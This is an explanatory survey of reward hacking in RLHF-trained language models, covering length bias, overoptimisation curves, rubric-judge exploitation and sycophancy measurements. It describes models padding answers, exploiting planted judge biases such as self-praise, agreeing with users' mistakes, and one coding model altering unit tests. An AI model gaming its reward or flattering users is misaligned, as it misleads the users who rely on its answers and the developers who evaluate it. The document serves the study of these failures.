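# Reward hacking in RLHF-trained language models: length bias, sycophancy and preference exploitation

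## How a chat model comes to exploit its reward

Reward hacking occurs when a measured reward rises without the improvement that its designers wanted the reward to track. Familiar examples in chat models are answers that grow longer without telling the reader more, agree with a user's mistake, or sound right but are wrong. All of these can arise from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to score highly on a learned measure of what people prefer.

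Developers learn the reward function from data because nobody can write it down. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values directly in one reward function. Picking the better of two answers is much easier, so RLHF starts with those comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF begins with a starting model, usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. It produces two answers to one prompt, and a rater, a person who compares answers for this purpose, picks the better. From many such picks the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. They tie scores to picks with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

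probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded picks as closely as possible. A one-point lead then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer would not change any probability. The score also does not separate content from other features. If the reward model has learned to give half a point for bullet lists, that counts as much as half a point for a correct fact.

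Then comes the optimisation. The policy, meaning the language model under training seen as a probability distribution over answers, writes answers; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that this differs from ordinary fine-tuning because the policy samples from its own current distribution. As that distribution moves, the reward model has to score answers less and less like the ones raters compared. To limit the drift, developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model:

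maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty cheap and the pursuit of reward hard. (Many papers write β for the weight of the penalty itself, which turns its meaning upside down.)

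Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it doesn't change the starting model's weights. That model draws N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This also shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 0.6 for N = 4 and 1.8 for N = 16.

### Reward model, rater and live feedback

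Writers disagree on whether quality must fall for something to count as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimisation that raises the proxy reward while degrading the true objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) also counts cases where quality stays the same, and gives an example from a production system. A prompt change led the system to adopt a judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the rate at which the judge accepted the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The wider definition is more useful for judging reported gains, because a reported gain is already false if quality has not improved.

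The fault can lie in the reward model, the raters or live feedback from users. A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so it can mispredict which response raters would prefer. Raters can also be wrong, because they share a misconception in the question or cannot check the code, and even a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will then reproduce their errors. A system can exploit live feedback during use through its context alone, with no change to its weights. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters brings the reward model closer to their judgments, which helps if the reward model was at fault but reinforces the errors if the raters were.

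### How a trait spreads

Suppose the reward is fixed, flaws included, and consider what optimisation does with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, answer this for any trait of an answer that one can put a number on. For a given prompt, the policy that best solves the penalised objective has a known form. It reweights the starting model:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

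Z is the average of the weight e^(β × reward) over the starting model's answers, and keeps the probabilities summing to one. An average under the new policy is therefore a weighted average under the old one. Subtract the old average, and a covariance remains, which is their Theorem 1:

change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. Since Z is positive, a trait spreads exactly when it correlates positively with the weight, whatever the reason for the correlation.

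Suppose one answer in five has a trait that adds 1 to the reward but nothing to quality, and the rest of the reward is distributed the same way in answers with and without it. At β = 1, each answer with the trait gets e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a comparable answer without it. Out of 100 answers, the 20 with the trait count for 54.4 and the other 80 count for 80, so the trait's share rises from 20% to about 40%. At β = 2, the factor is 7.39 and the share rises to about 65%.

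Best-of-N has the same effect. It weights each answer by a power of its rank in the reward distribution, and Shapira and colleagues derive a matching covariance formula. If answers with the trait always outscore the rest, the selected answer has the trait whenever at least one of the N draws does. This happens with probability 1 − 0.8^N, or 59% for best-of-4 and 97% for best-of-16. On average, about three of sixteen draws have the trait, so quality affects only the choice among those three.

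The shift depends heavily on how common the trait was at the start. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the shift contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. If p is 1% instead of 20%, β = 2 raises the share to only about 7%, and best-of-16 raises it to 15%. A trait that the starting model never shows cannot spread this way.

Comparing average rewards can also mislead. Suppose that nine in ten answers with the trait score −1 and one in ten scores 5, while every answer without it scores 0. Answers with the trait then score 0.4 points lower on average. Under weak pressure, at β = 0.1, their share falls slightly below 20%. At β = 1 it reaches 79%, because the exponential weighting strongly favours the few high scorers. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average reward determines the direction of the shift only when the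 pressure is weak. An audit that reports only average scores can therefore get the direction wrong for a heavily optimised model.

The best-of-N formula is exact for its sampling procedure, but the reweighting formula describes an ideal optimum that real training only approximates. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) partly address this by deriving the same kind of rule for each training step. The change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplied each answer's probability, which biologists call the Price equation. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, and each prompt included a hint about which answer another person had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the training hints were right half the time or more,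 the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The formula closely matched the measurements, but it is an identity, so it has to hold if the estimates are good. The stronger result is that hint-following spread even though the reward graded every answer correctly, because following the hint often led to the right answer in training.

### True quality rises, then falls

The spread of a useless trait explains why reward can rise faster than quality, but not why quality would fall. The classic measurement of that fall comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (OpenAI, October 2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed a measure of true quality that they could query very often, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons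 labelled by the gold model, and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Under the best-of-N curve, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For the same a and b, the reinforcement learning curve peaks later and declines more slowly, with the gain reaching zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b under both methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

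They offered an explanation for the two constants. If the proxy were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a higher proxy score would partly select for noise, but quality would still rise, only more slowly. With equal variances, it would rise half as much as the proxy. Such noise therefore can't explain a fall in quality, which they attributed mostly to answers outside the range on which the reward model had trained. In their example, longer answers may always be better among the training examples but stop being better at some length beyond them.

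The curves depend on several assumptions. The labels contained no noise, since the answer with the higher gold score always won. Nearly all of the reinforcement learning ran with the KL penalty set to zero. When Gao and colleagues turned the penalty on, it acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. The reinforcement learning formula fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Most important for applying the results, the set-up covers only faults in the reward model. It does not cover any gap between what raters pick and what they would want on reflection, because a model replaced the raters.

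Later work found the same rise and fall in quality in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. It fitted Gao's reinforcement learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithmic form of the curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from written rubrics. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

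Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects how far one can safely optimise. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL budget, where M is the number of comparisons. The dependence on M was tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fit was close, though for the smallest proxy the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M. Under either form, the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Here too, a model stood in for human raters, and the optimisation used best-of-N or an idealised reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy.

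### From a collection of cases to a common explanation

Lilian Weng's *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gathered definitions, proposed causes and examples from three decades of work in neighbouring fields: a boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same targets repeatedly, a summariser whose barely readable text scored well on an automatic metric, and a coding model that changed the unit tests. For RLHF, she separated the gold reward (what developers want), the human reward (what hurried and fallible raters record) and the proxy reward (what a model trained on those records predicts), with errors accumulating from one to the next. As of late 2024, she found, most work had defined the problem or shown that it existed, and practical mitigations were lacking, especially for language models.

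In an April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues try to explain these cases with one idea, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human aims have many dimensions, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and depend on context. A reward model reduces them to one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Over repeated rounds, the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other and may end up with the same blind spots. Verbosity and sycophancy belong to the lowest of the survey's four levels of exploitation, which covers surface features that the score still rewards because they correlated with approval in the data. The higher levels are, in ascending order, fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with tests and tools.

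Reward hacking is not inevitable under such compression, although Wang and colleagues call it so. As Wahi points out, a single number can rank the answers to a particular task perfectly well, and optimising a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant loses nothing. A flawed proxy also need not produce the rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues saw, since quality can improve throughout or decline from the start. The harm depends on which answers the proxy overrates and whether the policy can reach them. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 ICML paper, measured five high-quality current reward models and still found the familiar biases of length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Compression explains why some such bias is likely, but its size in a given reward model and its effect on a given policy have to be measured.

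## Testing whether a gain in reward is only a gain in length

Length is the easiest of these biases to measure because it only requires counting tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of helpfulness comparisons. WebGPT holds 19,600 human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack holds 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question sites, ranked by upvotes. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of answers written by a model that was prompted for one helpful and one unhelpful answer. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

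### Compare answers of similar length

Researchers can sort the answers of the starting model and the trained model by length into bands 20 tokens wide. In each band, they subtract the starting model's average reward from the trained model's. They then average these differences, weighting each band by the number of answers in it from both models. The result is the non-length reward gain, the rise in reward that remains between answers of similar length.

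In a toy case with two length bands, each model gives 100 answers. The starting model gives 80 short answers with reward 0 and 20 long ones with reward 1, an average of 0.2. The trained model gives 20 short answers with reward 0.1 and 80 long ones with reward 1.1, an average of 0.9. Average reward rises by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each band, so the non-length gain is 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the trained model giving 60 more long answers, which score one point higher than short ones.

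In the real experiments, the non-length share of the reward gain was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the two models' answers hardly overlapped in length, so few had a counterpart in the same length band. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so longer answers could not raise its reward much, which may partly explain the 53%.

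The non-length gain is a gain in reward, which may not be a gain in quality. If the trained model scores higher because it sounds more certain, the test counts all of that increase as non-length gain. A high share of non-length gain therefore does not rule out reward hacking, although a low share is a reason to suspect it.

### Train on length alone

If the learned reward model is picking up something useful, training on it should beat training on a token count. Singhal and colleagues replaced it with this formula:

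reward = 1 − |length/target − 1|

With a target of 120 tokens, an answer of 120 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 60 or 180 earns 0.5, regardless of its content. They kept the KL penalty, then had simulated judges built on OpenAI models compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 new prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates against the starting model and average answer lengths in tokens.

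| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so the top two rows are statistically indistinguishable. By this measure, the learned reward models gave no detectable improvement over a reward based only on token count.

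The bottom row tests whether the judges simply prefer long answers. It shows the results of drawing eight answers from the untrained starting model and keeping the longest, which adds length without changing anything else about how the model writes. On Stack, these answers won almost as often as those from the trained model, so a preference for length could explain most of the gain. On WebGPT and RLCD, they barely changed the win rate, even though they were longer than the answers from the model trained on length. Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers there. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty is responsible. Padding and repetition would take the policy far from the starting model, so writing more descriptive text may be the way to reach the target with the smallest penalty. This fits the results on WebGPT and RLCD, where answers trained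 without the penalty were even longer but won less often.

This experiment shows that a developer cannot tell from a win rate whether the reward model has learned anything beyond length. The popular summary, that RLHF only makes answers longer, overstates the result.

### Inspect the reward model

The training algorithm can itself lengthen answers, so longer answers after training do not prove that the reward model is at fault. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on AI-written code, cites an example in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. A bias in GRPO's optimisation lengthens answers, especially wrong ones, even when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness.

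One direct test of the reward model is to draw eight answers to each prompt and correlate their scores with their lengths. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Another test is to check how often the rule "always prefer the longer answer" matches the recorded choice in the training comparisons. It did so 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. On WebGPT, the trained reward model reached only 61.5% on held-out comparisons, about six points more than that rule.

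These imbalances look too mild to produce such strong correlations. To find out why they did, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it ranked the pair correctly and when it didn't. They suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs shapes the reward model because the model can't find a clear pattern in the rest.

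Whether reward rises or falls with length depends on what raters were asked to reward. One reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and training on it did not lengthen answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, which may explain the negative correlation.

### What the corrections cost

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove length bias at almost every stage of training. The win rates here are against ordinary RLHF, so a rate below 50% is a loss, and the figures in brackets are again average lengths in tokens.

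| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| KL penalty three times as heavy | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 44% (72) |
| Balanced data | no result | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Data augmentation | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |

The heavier KL penalty mostly reduced the total gain in reward. On WebGPT, it nearly halved the length of answers, but the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. On RLCD, answers did not get shorter, and the share of the gain not due to length fell from 27% to 19%. With the length penalty, which subtracted more reward from longer answers, reward failed to rise during training on two of the three datasets.

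Balancing means discarding comparisons until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer wins as often as it loses. On Stack, balancing gave the best result of all, with answers that were shorter than the starting model's and beat ordinary RLHF's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, which left little signal to train on. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even with balanced data. The method seems to need data with some other pattern that the reward model can learn.

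Data augmentation added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question is preferred to a good answer to a different question. These pairs teach relevance, and they cut the correlation between reward and length to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy. The trained policies benefited only on Stack, and on RLCD they wrote longer answers than before.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum has to fit the preference comparisons. An extra term in the training loss encourages the length output to correlate with token count and discourages the quality output from doing so. Developers then discard the length output. In a test on the OpenAssistant dataset, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about zero, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

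Chen and colleagues found that the corrected model still did worse than chance when raters had preferred the shorter answer, although the correction seems to have little downside overall. The model agreed with raters 45.4% of the time in those comparisons, up from 39.3%, and 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer. One likely reason is that the training loss computes the correlation between reward and length over a whole batch, which mixes answers to different prompts. That correlation can be zero even if longer answers still tend to score higher than shorter answers to the same prompt. Even so, policies trained with ODIN beat those trained with a length penalty when eight students compared answers of similar average length.

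Most of these costs come from judges that may themselves favour length, so a shorter policy that loses may not be worse. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to correct the judge. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They fitted a logistic regression to its verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model + c × tanh(standardised length difference) + instruction difficulty

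The tanh levels off, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. Setting the length difference to zero then gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. Asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before the correction, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after it. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

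A regression that corrects for length can also be gamed. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction attributed the losses to shortness and raised the rate to 25.9%. Constraining the length coefficient lowered that to 12.2%. The method therefore removes much of the reward for padding but introduces a smaller one for deliberate truncation.

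### When the longer answer is the better one

One objection is that a longer answer may score higher because it contains more. Singhal and colleagues concede this, and their samples support it. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then wrote a paragraph about the other options. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory, and the trained model gave a paragraph of speculation.

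The length-band test attributes the reward for extra words to length, whether or not those words carry useful information. The non-length share is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model has improved, but a good measure of how much of the claimed improvement needs other evidence. That evidence has to come from a test that varies length and holds correctness fixed.

*One Bias After Another* tests for length bias using school mathematics problems. Each problem has a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average), and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

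An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates chat models, was 49.5% accurate with the concise version and 83.7% accurate with the padded one. It could not tell right answers from wrong ones and was rewarding length. Padding lowered the accuracy of the four newer reward models by 7.5 to 25 points, in the worst case from 81.2% to 56.2%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A language model wrote the padded versions and may have introduced some errors that deserved a lower score, although the concise and padded versions were meant to have the same solution.

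Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, saw the same reversal in mathematics, where their baseline reward models scored longer answers markedly lower. In open-ended chat, training can still make answers longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO training doubled the answers of Qwen3-8B, a recent open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. After the reward was rescaled to account for length, the same model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens, so large gains on that benchmark evidently do not require longer answers.

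### Where the pressure goes next

Penalizing length can make a model's answers less accurate as well as shorter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a newer reward model, subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token. At the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy and the measured rate of sycophancy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

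Their explanation is that hedging makes answers longer and that reward models already penalize it. In *One Bias After Another*, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the accuracy of the five reward models by 22.6 points on average, which supports the second point. But a rise of 0.04 in confidence is small next to a fall of 15 points in accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. It used one small policy and one reward model, with four runs at each setting.

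A length correction can also reduce the bias across a dataset and still fail when the reward model is used to choose between responses. One method estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this method raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, by 3.11 points. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, where best-of-N selection takes place, all four newer models ended up penalising length, three of them by more than their original bias. On mathematics problems, the correction made all five models favour length, and one lost 3.6 points of best-of-N accuracy.

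*One Bias After Another* uses a gentler correction. It finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates padded from concise answers, and removes that component before the model computes a score. This raised the accuracy of the worst of the newer models on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5%, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Under best-of-64 sampling, the average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five models.

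Yang and colleagues' method does not need a developer to name the bias in advance. It splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that predicts preferences and a part that should not, and trains the second to carry no information about reward. Average reward then barely varied across length bands (standard deviation 0.03). But each band pools responses to different problems, so, as with ODIN, this result shows little about how the reward model ranks responses to the same problem. The trained policies are better evidence, as they answered 74.0% of the mathematics test problems correctly, against 67.8% with a standard reward model. A rival method designed to filter out irrelevant features had a reward model almost as accurate as the standard one (66.1% against 67.9%), but its policy solved only 48.0% of the problems, well below the starting model's 66.9%.

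Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. Any benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers can give identical results for a correction that works, one that moves the bias elsewhere and one that lowers quality, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. This is because optimisation reweights whatever the starting model tends to write, which the fixed set may not contain. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out a substitute bias. They recommend running the corrected reward model through best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting models, and reporting correctness together with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

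### Rubrics have the same weakness

Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a written rubric. The rubric need not mention length, and specific criteria leave less to the language model's own preferences. But those preferences can still affect the scores, and the rubric can be incomplete.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the judge to test whether a policy would exploit them. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, blessing phrases or self-praise. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and medical questions, with one planted bias at a time. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting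 between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation generally began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise did the most harm. On the medical benchmark, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The paper cites reports of length bias in real rubric systems, but length was not among the biases planted in this experiment. By the same reasoning, we would expect models to exploit length early, because it often accompanies good answers.

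An incomplete rubric can give misleading results even when the judge applies it accurately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of frontier models compared answers to medical questions from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. A developer who looked only at the rubric-based results would have seen a clear success, although the judgments made without the rubric may have their own biases.

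To catch errors by the judge, *Rubric Dropout* proposes a check that takes little compute to run during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers, and the developer tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects. Missing criteria need a different remedy, because both judges grade against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects before training begins.

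## Tracing sycophancy to its source

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with a mistaken belief. A single answer rarely proves it, because a model that repeats a user's error may lack the correct information. Researchers therefore give a model the same task several times and change only what the user appears to believe.

### Measuring the behaviour

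Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran four tests of this kind on five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one, the user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In another, the user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues separately counted how often assistants switched to a wrong answer, which is a more serious failure than apologising.

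Even when users said they were really not sure about the wrong answer they suggested, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. In the last test, users asked for an analysis of a famous poem and credited it to the wrong poet. All the assistants could name the right poet when asked, but they often repeated the user's error.

For current models, measured sycophancy depends heavily on the test. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student doubts a correct solution to an engineering problem. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the solution in 98.5% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 96.5%, but GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, confirmed it in only 46.5%. In *FIGS* (2026), which uses longer conversations, GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy tests. The eight models tested had failure rates from 26.2% to 64.4%. Sycophancy also varies by topic. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic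 study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall but in 38% of those about spirituality.

A model can also appear free of sycophancy under one phrasing but not another. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, gave 106 models choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less often when the user ended the question with "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. But when users said they had already settled on a name, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

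### Sycophancy before RLHF

All five of Sharma's assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the four tests could not show whether the feedback caused the sycophancy. An earlier result suggested that it did not. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that Anthropic's models were about equally sycophantic after any number of RLHF steps, including none. In their test, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, users first state a view they hold, for example on politics, and then ask a multiple-choice question.

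OpenAI's base models, by contrast, showed little or no sycophancy when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist reran one set of these questions on them (recounted in Yao, Parihar et al., *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 2026). The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some fine-tuned models agreed far more often, including text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned without reinforcement learning.

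In the discussion that followed, an author of the original paper pointed out that it had counted how often the agreeing option was the more probable one, while the rerun averaged that option's probability. A model that always gives the agreeing option a probability of 55% scores 100% by the first method and 55% by the second. But rescoring the rerun barely changed its results. The prompts also differed, since the original ones ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding this raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% and lowered that of a newer base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Neither difference explains the gap, and the two companies' base models may really have differed.

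Yao and colleagues found that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 open checkpoints, from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions of fact. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. After a bare objection, base models largely kept their stated answers, while every later checkpoint, including those with only supervised fine-tuning, gave them up more often. If the objection named an alternative, most of the later models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than weighing evidence.

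Counting changed answers can give a misleading measure of how much a user's claim influences a model. Suppose the claim reduces the correct answer's lead by two points, measured in log-odds, in both a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the lead was one point in the base model and three in the fine-tuned one, only the base model changes its answer, although the claim moved both equally.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracks sycophancy in three open model families through every training stage. The table gives their scores in percent. The tests measure how often a model drops a correct answer under pressure, echoes an opinion, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

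| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
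| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning raised it much more for opinions and self-image. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had found the same in Google's PaLM models, where fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version to follow instructions made it side with the user's opinion 26% more often. The high base scores in the first three rows seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the tests differ, since these models faced escalating rebuttals with arguments and citations rather than a bare objection.

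Whether preference training appears to increase sycophancy also depends on the test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. Developers made most of the comparisons by pairing an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model and marking the strong model's answer as better, so human raters can't explain the increase. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language-model judge labelled under 1% of this data as sycophantic, with more of it among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the trained model's sycophancy closely followed how sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was relative to the one that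 wrote the rejected answers. Preference training can therefore pass on a trait of the model that wrote the preferred answers, even when those answers hardly show it.

These three open recipes all trained the policy directly on comparisons at the preference stage, rather than using the classic form of RLHF. Their results therefore provide little evidence about reinforcement learning against a reward model built from human choices.

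### What the raters and the reward model favoured

Sharma and colleagues examined Anthropic's human preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a logistic regression on these features to predict which answer the raters preferred. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features capture most of what such a model learns.

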